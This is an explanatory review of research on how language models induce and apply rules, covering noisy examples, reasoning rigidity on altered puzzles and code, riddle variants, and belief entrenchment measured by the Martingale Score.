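A wrong example can also lead to the rejection of a correct rule, just as a slip in applying the rule can, even if the model applies the rule perfectly. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write rules as Python functions and ran the functions, which removed errors of application. Each task had ten visible examples. At 10% noise, one of the ten had a wrong output, and the prompt warned that this was possible. A loop that accepts only rules that fit all ten examples would then reject the true rule.

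The researchers' own method, Sample-steered Rule Refinement, tolerates wrong examples better. The model proposes rules from the full set of examples and from random subsets, some of which will contain no errors. A program scores each rule on all the examples. The model then sees examples that the best rule gets right and examples it gets wrong, and a revised rule replaces it only if it matches more examples. The loop can stop once a rule's score reaches a set threshold. When one in ten examples was wrong, GPT-4o solved 57.2% of List Functions tasks with this method and 39.6% with Self-Refine.

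Average accuracy can hide how much noise changes the results. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tried 100 tasks based on the Atbash cipher, which replaces A with Z, B with Y and so on. It solved 65 with clean examples and 65 with noisy ones. But with noisy examples, it failed 15 tasks it had solved with clean ones and solved 15 it had failed. Some of those 30 results might also have changed on a second run with clean examples, so noise may not have caused all the changes.

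### Right answers without the right rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, found what seems to be the opposite gap. They showed models five examples of a rule such as [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C], then asked for the rule in one test and the output for a new list in another. On lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the correct rule 41% of the time but gave the correct output 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

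The models seem to have relied heavily on nearby examples. On lists of five numbers, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84% when every number in each example was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list. It was 66% with random examples, and 49% when every number differed by more than 1.

The two findings are compatible, because Qiu and colleagues told GPT-4 to follow a particular rule, while models in the MIRAGE test could reach the output by any method. They also suggest a further problem with self-checking. If a model predicts an output by analogy with a similar example, it hasn't tested the rule, so it could approve a wrong rule as easily as reject a right one.

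Self-checking can still work when the rule is easy to apply. The MIRAGE rules needed only simple arithmetic, which most of the models could do almost perfectly. A version of hypothesis refinement without outside tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy at stating list rules from 46% to 66%, but just putting five worked examples in the prompt raised it to 63%.

Five examples may also fit more than one rule, so a reasonable rule could be marked wrong. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) ruled this out by supplying 100 or 200 labelled examples that only one rule could explain. Four older open models still often predicted new labels well without recovering the rule. Their rules tended to include irrelevant attributes and accept too many values of the relevant ones.

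### Can step-by-step reasoning make induction worse?

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could infer the rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games from short game records. Some rules were standard and others were invented, such as having a chess piece move any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the standard rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

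Jin and colleagues explain this by treating reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. Let eₖ be the error in the belief after step k:

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here γₖ is how far the model moves its belief, αₖ is how well the current sub-question targets the remaining error, and εₖ is random error in the answer. Ignoring random error, if γ = 0.5, a perfectly targeted sub-question (α = 1) halves the remaining error, while a misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it by 25%.

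They argue from this that reasoning has a best length, after which errors build up, but the equation alone doesn't establish that. If γ stays constant and the other two quantities are drawn independently from the same distributions at every step, the expected squared error either keeps falling or keeps rising. A best length in between requires later steps to differ from earlier ones, for instance because the questions get worse. Annotators also attributed only 1–8% of the failures they classified to stopping too early or too late.

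In most settings, over 80% of failures were mistakes in answering the sub-questions. The most common was doing arithmetic where it made no sense, such as treating card suits as numbers, which accounted for 526 of DeepSeek-R1's 1,109 failures in chess. Models also generalised from too few moves or invented constraints. These mistakes mostly explain why a model never finds the right rule, although making them while checking a correct rule could lead the model to abandon it. Accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice rose by 20–40% when prompts imposed a fixed sequence of steps, gave worked examples without arithmetic and limited the length.

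Jin and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models differed from the others in other ways too, including size. Two of them, QwQ and the version of DeepSeek-R1 used, had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. Jhaveri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking mode on and off in the same Qwen3 models. Thinking raised success in their number game at every model size. Jin and colleagues have good evidence that reasoning can go wrong on unfamiliar rules, but not that it generally makes induction worse.

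### Has the gap closed in newer models?

Models' difficulty in applying rules seems to have shrunk a great deal when the rules are clearly stated. *OdysseyArena* (2026) tested models in interactive environments with hidden rules. Leading models succeeded almost every time when the prompt explained the rules, but did much worse when they had to discover them. Qiu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with GPT-4, whose weakness was in applying rules.

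Acting on a rule over many steps can still be harder than giving an answer. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses text adventures in which, for example, the weapon needed to defeat a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role. Models either named the answer directly or had to carry out the whole quest. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on direct answers was higher than its quest score, by 0.10 when choosing an item and by 0.27 when working out a sequence of actions. Qwen3.5-27B's direct-answer accuracy was 0.20 higher than its quest score for items but 0.11 lower for action sequences. The quest score also penalises extra attempts, so not all of the difference comes from failing to act on a known answer.

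Long inputs also lead to errors, at least in older models. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could tell if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The model was instructed to scan from left to right and switch its answer to false at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

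None of these studies repeats the original comparison by having an interpreter and a current model apply the same rules. Running a rule as code prevents the model from misapplying it, but doesn't stop the model from revising it badly. Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, and executed their code on the examples. Zhu attributes many failures of ordinary self-refinement to patches for particular examples, similar to those GPT-4 made in 2023. In Zhu's alternative, the model keeps a written rule and discards its other reasoning between stages. After each failure, it must revise the rule and rewrite the code from scratch. This raised GPT-5.5's first-run score from 51.9% to 60.6%, and Gemini's from 54.4% to 62.4%.

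### Do the errors favour familiar rules?

A model that misapplies all rules at the same rate will reject some valid ones, but because it is unreliable rather than because of confirmation bias. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving the model a familiar rule and an unfamiliar one of equal complexity, and comparing how accurately it applies them. If most of the errors involve the unfamiliar rule, the model's self-checking favours familiar rules.

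Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, came close to this test with two-digit addition in different number bases. The procedure is the same in each base except for when to carry, which in base 9 is at nine instead of ten. The researchers told GPT-4 which base to use. In a separate experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 code for the addition and asked it to predict the output.

| Base | GPT-4, told the base | GPT-3.5, following code |
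|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| 8 | 60.0% | 39.8% |
| 9 | 69.7% | 19.6% |
| 11 | 55.1% | 15.2% |
| 16 | 81.9% | 64.0% |

GPT-4 could also infer the base from eight examples and write a program for it, and in all five bases the programs gave the correct answer to every sum when run in Python. So GPT-4 could find the unfamiliar rules but not apply them reliably itself. Under the formula aᵏ, its accuracy implies that a correct base-10 rule would pass its own check on eight examples about 99% of the time, and a correct base-9 rule about 6% of the time. This again assumes independent errors and no help from seeing the expected answers.

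The pattern doesn't hold for every task. GPT-4 made no errors when Cheng and colleagues asked it to identify the subject, verb and object in sentences with any of five unusual word orders. GPT-3.5 placed objects in a room correctly 27.3% of the time with normal compass directions, but 70.2% with north and south swapped.

Familiarity can also affect which rules a model proposes. The Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, is about as complex as Atbash but better known. With clean examples, Li, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 68.3% of Caesar tasks and 48.0% of Atbash tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 50.0% and 21.7%. Models often mistook Atbash for a Caesar shift. Python applied the rules in this experiment, so the difference arose before any checking.

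Familiar words seem to affect models' performance less than familiar rules do. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the colour names in MiniSCAN with made-up words, GPT-4's success rate with a single proposed rule fell from 46% to 38%. Two and a half years later, Zheng and colleagues found that made-up names had no noticeable effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

The addition results justify calling the errors biased towards the familiar rule, at least in those 2023 models. Calling them confirmation bias requires knowing what the wrong answers were, which accuracy scores don't show. In base 8, 36 + 33 is 71, while in base 10 it is 69. A model that answers 70 has made an ordinary slip, but one that answers 69 has used the base-10 rule instead of the base-8 rule it was supposed to check, and will then reject the base-8 rule because of a prediction the base-10 rule made.

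## Reasoning rigidity: why models distrust unusual conditions

A model can understand an unusual condition, repeat it correctly, and then fall back on a familiar line of reasoning that the condition rules out. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this reasoning rigidity in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. It differs from the failures in the last section, many of which may have been slips in applying a rule, because a rigid model can calculate everything correctly and still solve a different problem from the one it was given.

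One puzzle alters the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci numbers. In the original, a pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model without long reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and applied the Fibonacci growth pattern anyway.

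### The altered problems

Jang and colleagues' test set contains 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. The mathematics problems are altered versions of problems from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and from the hardest level of the MATH500 benchmark. GPT-4o-mini proposed five altered versions of each of 220 original problems. Another model, o4-mini, filtered out versions that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a human annotator checked the rest. This left 84 of the 1,100 versions, 34 based on AIME and 50 on MATH500.

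The puzzles are altered versions of ten classics, and the changes make the answers trivial. In one well-known classic, the solver must use a balance scale to find the one heavy coin among twelve. The altered version mentions a rumour that one coin is heavier but adds that all the coins are identical, so the right answer is that no coin is heavier.

A wrong answer to such a problem could come from misreading it, so Jang and colleagues scored only the attempts in which the model seemed to have understood the condition. Let cₖ be 1 if attempt k gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let pₖ be 1 if the model understood the condition and 0 otherwise. Their measure is:

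p-pass@1 = (sum of cₖ × pₖ) / (sum of pₖ)

If a model makes ten attempts, understands the condition in eight, and gets four of those eight right, it scores 50%. GPT-4o-mini set pₖ by comparing the first 15 paragraphs of the model's reasoning with a reference solution.

Four of the models they tested can run with thinking mode on or off, which gives the cleanest comparison. The table shows p-pass@1.

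| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | AIME, off | AIME, on | MATH500, off | MATH500, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% | 45% | 33% | 51% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% | 46% | 24% | 55% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% | 58% | 57% | 42% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% | 59% | 50% | 57% | 56% |

Thinking hurt both Qwen models badly on all three sets. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the puzzles and MATH500, or to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on either set of mathematics problems. So long reasoning does not inevitably make models rigid, and something in how developers train particular models probably matters. Jang and colleagues did not identify which part of the training is responsible.

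Misreading explains few of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers on the puzzles. With thinking on, the model understood the condition in 96% of attempts, according to the judge, but answered only 37% of all attempts correctly.

### Problems with the measure and the answer key

The measure probably favours models that write short answers. If the whole answer fits into 15 paragraphs, the judge sees the solution as well as the model's reading of the problem. A wrong solution will differ from the reference, so the judge may count the attempt as a misunderstanding and drop it from the score.

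This doesn't undermine the Qwen3-32B result, because its ordinary accuracy on the puzzles also fell, from 68% to 37%. But it can change the conclusion for other models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on an earlier Qwen model, had higher ordinary accuracy on the puzzles than that model (38% against 30%) but a slightly lower p-pass@1 (39% against 41%). The measure fails for Satori-7B, another reasoning model, which got 5% of its attempts at the altered AIME problems right but had a p-pass@1 of 53%, because the judge counted only 6% of the attempts as understood.

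Some of the mathematics problems are also flawed. Of the six that Jang and colleagues print with solutions, two have wrong answers. One problem is to find all real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the printed answer is 3 and −1. But x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. Another is to find the smallest positive value of a fraction. The printed answer is 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) meets all the conditions and equals 1/84. A third problem is to find the least possible value of a + b, but there is none, because b can be any real number above 1.

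Six examples can't establish how common such errors are among all 84 problems. But a model that reasons carefully is more likely to notice that −1 doesn't work, and its answer would then not match the key. Thinking may therefore do less harm than the mathematics scores suggest. The puzzles are better evidence, since their answers need almost no calculation.

### How the familiar solution takes over

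To see where the reasoning went wrong, Jang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and converted each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They checked whether each paragraph was closer to the solution of the original problem or to the solution of the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution.

Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. A model can apparently consider the familiar solution for a while and still return to the stated problem. In wrong answers by reasoning models, the ratio rose through the trace, while models without long reasoning showed no consistent pattern.

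A trace that ends in the Fibonacci sequence will naturally resemble the Fibonacci solution, so the ratio partly reflects that the answer was wrong. Cutting the reasoning short is a more informative test. Jang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B by adding a sentence, after a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), that told it to answer immediately. The table gives p-pass@1 on the altered and original AIME problems.

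| Tokens allowed for reasoning | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 54% | 31% |
| 6,000 | 44% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 58% |
| No forced stop | 33% | 75% |

Qwen3-32B did better on the altered problems and worse on the originals as the token limit got shorter. The same happened on MATH500, where a 2,000-token limit raised the score on altered problems from 35% to 51% and lowered it on the originals from 88% to 69%. A user who doesn't know whether a problem contains an unusual condition therefore can't tell which limit to choose.

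Shorter reasoning doesn't help every model either. On the altered MATH500 problems, o4-mini scored 39% at its low reasoning setting, 52% at medium and 53% at high. The main comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* uses the low-setting score, which makes o4-mini look more rigid than it does at the higher settings.

### Overload, distrust and partial attention

Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three patterns, all of which could turn the infertile rabbits back into Fibonacci's.

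In *interpretation overload*, the model considers several readings of a condition that has one obvious meaning, and may shift between them as it reasons. In the rabbit answer, for example, the model turned "permanently infertile" into "infertile for now".

In *input distrust*, the model attributes an unusual condition to a typo, a bad translation or some other input error. It might decide, for example, that the author meant to write "fertile". In one actual case, the model was told that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, the classic puzzle of moving discs between three pegs. It treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

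In *partial instruction attention*, the model focuses on one part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable. In the rabbit problem, it might focus on how many pairs there will be after a year and ignore the word "infertile".

Reminding the model of the condition might correct partial attention. It is less likely to correct input distrust, because a model that treats the condition as a typo has already noticed it. In the median example, such a model might even treat a failed test as further evidence that the specification was garbled.

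### When a slip really is the likelier explanation

Distrust of an odd condition can be reasonable. People make mistakes when they copy out problems, and well-known problems turn up far more often than altered ones. Suppose that 99% of texts resembling a certain problem are the familiar version and 1% are a deliberately unusual one. Suppose also that 1% of the familiar texts contain a slip that produces exactly the odd wording in front of the model, and that half of the unusual ones have that wording on purpose. Then:

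P(slip | odd wording) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

On these figures, a model that treats the wording as a mistake will be right about two times in three.

The result depends heavily on how easily a slip could produce the wording. A writer can drop a "not" or type the wrong number without noticing, but is very unlikely to insert "permanently infertile" by accident. If only one familiar text in 10,000 contained that slip, the probability would fall from 66% to about 2%. It is hard to imagine a slip producing a whole sentence that denies the problem is the Tower of Hanoi.

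The argument also implies that a model should doubt the wording less when the user says the text contains no errors. If that assurance is ten times as likely to accompany a deliberately unusual problem as a slip, the 66% probability of a slip falls to about 17%, and a model that had doubted the wording for good reason should mostly stop doubting it.

Jang and colleagues tested three versions of a hint telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it had to follow the instructions. On the altered AIME problems, the model's score rose from 33% to 38%, 41% or 45%, depending on the version. On MATH500, the highest score with a hint was 47%, up from 35%. Each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so even the larger gains are uncertain.

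Doubt about typos may therefore explain part of the failure, but most of the failure remained after the assurance. The best AIME score with a hint was also no higher than Qwen3-32B scored with thinking off and no hint. The test isn't perfect, since a model might distrust the assurance too, and would have been right to do so for the problem that has no least value.

Even when unusual wording is probably a slip, a model can answer the question as written and mention that the wording looks odd, rather than quietly solving the familiar problem. The user can then correct the wording if it was a slip, and has the right answer if it was deliberate.

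### Code in which familiar names change meaning

In code, the appeal to typos is much weaker, because the computer carries out what the programmer wrote, whatever the programmer meant. In 2023, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put this to the test with a single line of Python:

`len, print = print, len`

Normally, *len* returns the length of a value and *print* displays the value. This line swaps the two names, so a function that displays the length of x must now use `len(print(x))`, although `print(len(x))` looks far more natural.

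"The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail" tested language models on 1,000 Python functions from public code, each placed below a line that swapped the names of two built-in functions, such as `len, print = print, len`. It compared how probable the models found two continuations, one that respected the swap and one that ignored it. Every model preferred the one that ignored the swap every time. In two families of general text models, OPT and GPT-3, larger models preferred it more strongly, probably because they had learned the usual patterns better. Models trained mainly on code showed no clear trend with size.

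These were raw probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to produce a given text rather than what answer it would give after reasoning. But chat models did little better when shown both programs and asked to choose. Anthropic's models picked the right one 10–18% of the time, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the old meanings were misleading them.

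Two years later, Thimmaiah and colleagues used their altered programming language to extend the idea to reasoning models. Before the main test, they asked the models to match each formal rule to its plain-English description. Most did so almost perfectly, even for the altered rules. The models' failures on the main test therefore came mostly from not using rules they could read, which closely fits the definition of rigidity.

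In the main test, models had to give the final values of a program's variables. The table shows accuracy on short human-written programs, with the rules written in the simpler of two notations. The last two columns cover the version in which "+" subtracts and the version in an unfamiliar script.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
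| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Comparing those two columns separates unfamiliarity from bias, because only in the swapped version can the model apply an old rule instead of the stated one. Unfamiliar characters lowered DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's score by 21 points, while swapped meanings lowered it by 72. The difference is good evidence that the familiar meaning interferes with the stated one. The accuracy scores for addition in other number bases could not establish this.

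Writing out the steps raised Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy from 29% to 75% under the usual meanings, but the interference remained, and accuracy with swapped meanings stayed at 3–4%. The steps seem to have helped the model follow a program without making it follow the new rules.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could apply the swapped meanings on programs with a median length of 19 lines, but it struggled on machine-generated programs with a median of nearly 800 lines. On the longer programs, its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings and 26% or 39% with swapped meanings, depending on the notation. A model may be able to follow an unusual rule for a few steps but stop following it over hundreds.

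### An easier task reverses the order

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) gave open models an easier task. The models only had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule it broke. Five in six programs contained one deliberate error, such as a division by zero or a *break* outside a loop.

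On human-written programs, the median loss was 19 points with swapped meanings and 32 with new symbols, the reverse of the earlier order. This is weak evidence against interference from old meanings, because whether "+" adds or subtracts seldom affects whether a program runs. The swap does disguise one of the five errors, because division is written with the multiplication sign and a division by zero looks like a harmless multiplication by zero. Programs with this error make up a sixth of the set, so a model that missed all of them would lose about 17 points, close to the median loss for swapped meanings.

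The new symbols also replaced command words such as *break* and *continue*, which the swap left unchanged. Marinov and colleagues found that the new symbols hurt performance most on errors involving those commands. Weaker models seem to have had trouble with the characters themselves. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest models, showed the same order as before. Under the simpler notation, it scored 99% with the usual meanings, 98% with new symbols and 77% with swapped meanings.

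Most of the mistakes on short programs were approvals of faulty programs. On the longest programs, the three strongest models also rejected valid ones, between 341 and 453 times each across all versions of the rules. Each model seems to have judged 984 valid programs in that group, which would put the false rejection rate at 35–46%. A debugging loop that acted on those verdicts would try to fix code that already worked.

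### Riddles without a trick

The tests of altered problems so far mostly used models that developers have since replaced. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave the same questions to 100 people.

They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived.

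| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered riddles much easier, but all nine models did worse on them. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and was the most accurate overall, at 91%.

Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues tested which riddles each model had memorised by showing it the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved the original and the less often they solved an altered version.

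Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that the models are rational to expect a trick, since texts that look like riddles nearly always contain one. They reply that, whatever we call this habit, the models don't check whether the content calls for a trick. That describes the failure fairly but doesn't quite answer the defence, which is that the habit is sensible on average. The human scores are a better answer, because most people could tell from the wording alone that no trick was needed, so the text contained enough information to override the expectation.

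None of the nine models ran in thinking mode, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation. Thinking might have helped them notice the change, or it might have made them more likely to reason as if it were the familiar riddle, as happened with Qwen3-32B on the altered puzzles.

### Does thinking help newer models?

*BrainBench* (Yuzhe Tang, 2026) provides some evidence on thinking mode from 100 questions designed to provoke a plausible wrong answer. In one, a model must decide whether someone returning a rental car to an agency across the street should walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but that would leave the car behind. Unlike the infertile rabbit example, such questions often leave the decisive condition unstated, so they test whether a model notices a requirement as well as whether it respects it.

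Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking had the highest accuracy, 80.3%, and GPT-4o had 39.7%. Thinking added about 3 points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but its effect by category ranged from a 33-point gain for Claude on questions about what a speaker really means to a 27-point loss for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics.

Those swings rest on very little data, since each category has only five questions. The method description lists ten runs per question, but the total of 300 answers per model implies three. If there were three, a loss of 27 points would be four answers out of 15. The overall gain of 3 points is better evidence, and it suggests that thinking no longer hurts performance the way it did for the Qwen3 models, at least on these questions. The claim that anyone would find the questions easy is untested because there is no human baseline.

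Elementary mistakes have since become rarer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group was based on a question that at least one of five models from earlier that year had answered incorrectly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and every variant.

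Some of that drop comes from compounding, as with repeated rule checks (0.97⁴ is about 0.89). Compounding also affects a debugging loop, because the model has to respect an unusual rule when it writes the program, when it reviews it and each time it revises it.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so failures on text alone were rarer still. Some text questions come close to testing rigidity, including a category that asks models to manipulate symbols strictly by rule while ignoring their usual meanings and another that asks them to follow instructions that go against their natural output. But Kelly and colleagues did not build the exam around altered versions of famous problems. The high scores suggest that rigidity is less common in the best current models, but they don't measure how those models treat a condition that contradicts a familiar problem.

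## Belief entrenchment: what repeated self-critique does to a first answer

In a debugging loop, a model judges its own work several times. If its first median function wrongly averages the two middle values, each review can catch the mistake, but it can also make the model more confident in its answer. Belief entrenchment is a systematic tendency for further reasoning to move a belief in the direction it already leaned. Several experiments have found it in language models, but others have found nearly the opposite, with models giving up correct answers as soon as someone questions them.

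### Counting one opinion three times

The argument that self-critique entrenches a first answer has three premises. First, the critic shares the author's expectations because the same model does both jobs. Whatever made 2.5 look like the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] during writing will make it look right during review. Second, intrinsic self-correction adds no new evidence, because the reviewer sees only the task and the draft, which the author already had. Third, the loop still treats each approval as evidence, either through a rule such as "stop after three approvals" or because the model reads its earlier verdicts and becomes more confident.

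Suppose a program has a 60% chance of being right, and a reviewer approves 90% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones. After one approval:

P(right | approved) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

This first step is sound because the reviewer approves right programs three times as often as wrong ones. An approval therefore triples the odds that the program is right, from 1.5 to 4.5. If two more reviewers with unrelated blind spots also approved, the odds would rise to 13.5 and then 40.5, a probability of 98%.

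But if the same model repeats the same judgement, the second and third approvals follow from the first whether or not the program is right, so the probability is still 82%. About 18 in 100 of the programs the loop approves will be wrong, even if it reports a probability of 98%, which implies only 2 in 100.

Rejections compound in the same way. One rejection lowers the 60% to 18%, but counting that same rejection three times lowers it to 0.4%, so a correct program that looks odd has almost no chance of being kept.

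Real models don't repeat themselves exactly, because their output is partly random. Suppose a reviewer that has approved a program once will approve it again 98% of the time if the program is correct and 90% of the time if it is wrong. A second approval then raises the probability that the program is correct only from 82% to 83%.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. A reviewer who works through [1, 2, 3, 4] by hand and compares the result with the specification may notice something the author missed, because a model, unlike an ideal reasoner, hasn't already drawn every consequence of the information it has. One careful review can therefore help without outside information, but repeating it by the same method should help much less.

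The first premise matters most for counterintuitive rules. The reviewer's 90% and 30% are averages over ordinary programs. A reviewer that expects the two middle values to be averaged might approve only 30% of correct lower-median functions and 90% of wrong ones. Its approval would then be evidence against the program, lowering the chance that the program is right from 60% to 33%. The reviewer has no way to detect that its judgments are reversed for this rule.

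### The Martingale Score

It is hard to judge from one example whether a model has become surer without good reason, since a good argument may have strengthened its belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for a pattern across many examples.

They started from a property of rational belief. Before the review described above, the program has a 60% chance of being right. The reviewer will approve with probability 0.66, which raises the chance to 0.82, or reject with probability 0.34, which lowers it to 0.18. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.60 again. Someone who expected the review to raise the figure on average should have raised it already. If b is a belief and Δb the change in it, then for every starting value p:

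E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0

Statisticians call this the martingale property. To test for violations, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to many pairs of first and last beliefs:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. Suppose a model's belief moves from 0.7 to 0.8 on one question and from 0.3 to 0.2 on another. The changes differ by 0.2 and the starting beliefs differ by 0.4, so the slope is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, and a negative score means the gap between them tends to shrink. At zero, the starting belief doesn't help predict the change.

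The score doesn't detect every kind of double counting. Suppose the loop counts each verdict three times, using the same reviewer, whose verdict depends on the program and not on the model's existing belief. On average, a belief of 0.60 then ends at 0.646 and a belief of 0.40 ends at 0.512. Both figures are wrong, but the slope is about −0.33. The score can be positive only when verdicts follow the model's existing leaning, so it tests the first premise better than the third.

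He et al. tested six models in three domains. For forecasting, the models estimated the chances of future events in questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They also considered opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of a position, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and assigned a belief between 0 and 1 after every step.

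The models worked with no special prompt, with a "critical" prompt telling them to consider that they might be wrong, or with a "conforming" prompt telling them to argue only for their existing belief. These are the scores for step-by-step reasoning in two of the domains:

| Model | Forecasting: none | Critical | Conforming | ChangeMyView: none | Critical | Conforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
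| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.142 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.116 | 0.144 |

A score of 0.10 means a belief that starts 0.1 higher rises by an extra 0.01 per step, which can add up over a long chain. Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, 51 were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for ChangeMyView, so entrenchment was worse where the answer depended more on judgement.

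Asking for critical thinking barely helped. The average across all set-ups was 0.072 with the critical prompt and 0.075 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, was the least prone to entrenchment, but He and colleagues did not study such models systematically.

Two copies of a model also debated each other from opposite sides. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. But on the conference papers, debate produced the highest score of all, 0.25, so assigning a copy to disagree does not reliably prevent entrenchment.

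GPT-4o was instructed to report its own belief as an independent observer, so its scores reflect where the written reasoning would lead a reader. This may differ from the confidence of the model that wrote the reasoning. For a user deciding whether to trust a model's review, the effect on a reader arguably matters more.

### Is the first answer simply too hedged?

A positive score can also come from underconfident first answers. Suppose events that a model first rates 70% likely happen 80% of the time, and those it rates 30% likely happen 20% of the time. Revising 70% to 80% and 30% to 20% is then correct, but the slope is still 0.5, as in the earlier example. The score shows that the first and last beliefs are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

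Forecast accuracy helps separate the two explanations. He and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of 0 went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one above 0.25. If the models were only correcting their early caution, we would not expect higher Martingale Scores to go with worse forecasts.

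However, the updates moved forecasts slightly closer to the truth on average, as the hedging explanation would predict. The two findings are compatible because the Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model gives five events a 60% chance each and three of them happen. Its average distance from the truth is 0.48 and its Brier score is 0.24. Raising all five forecasts to 90% moves them towards the more common outcome, which reduces the average distance to 0.42, but 90% is far above the rate at which the events happened, so the Brier score worsens to 0.33.

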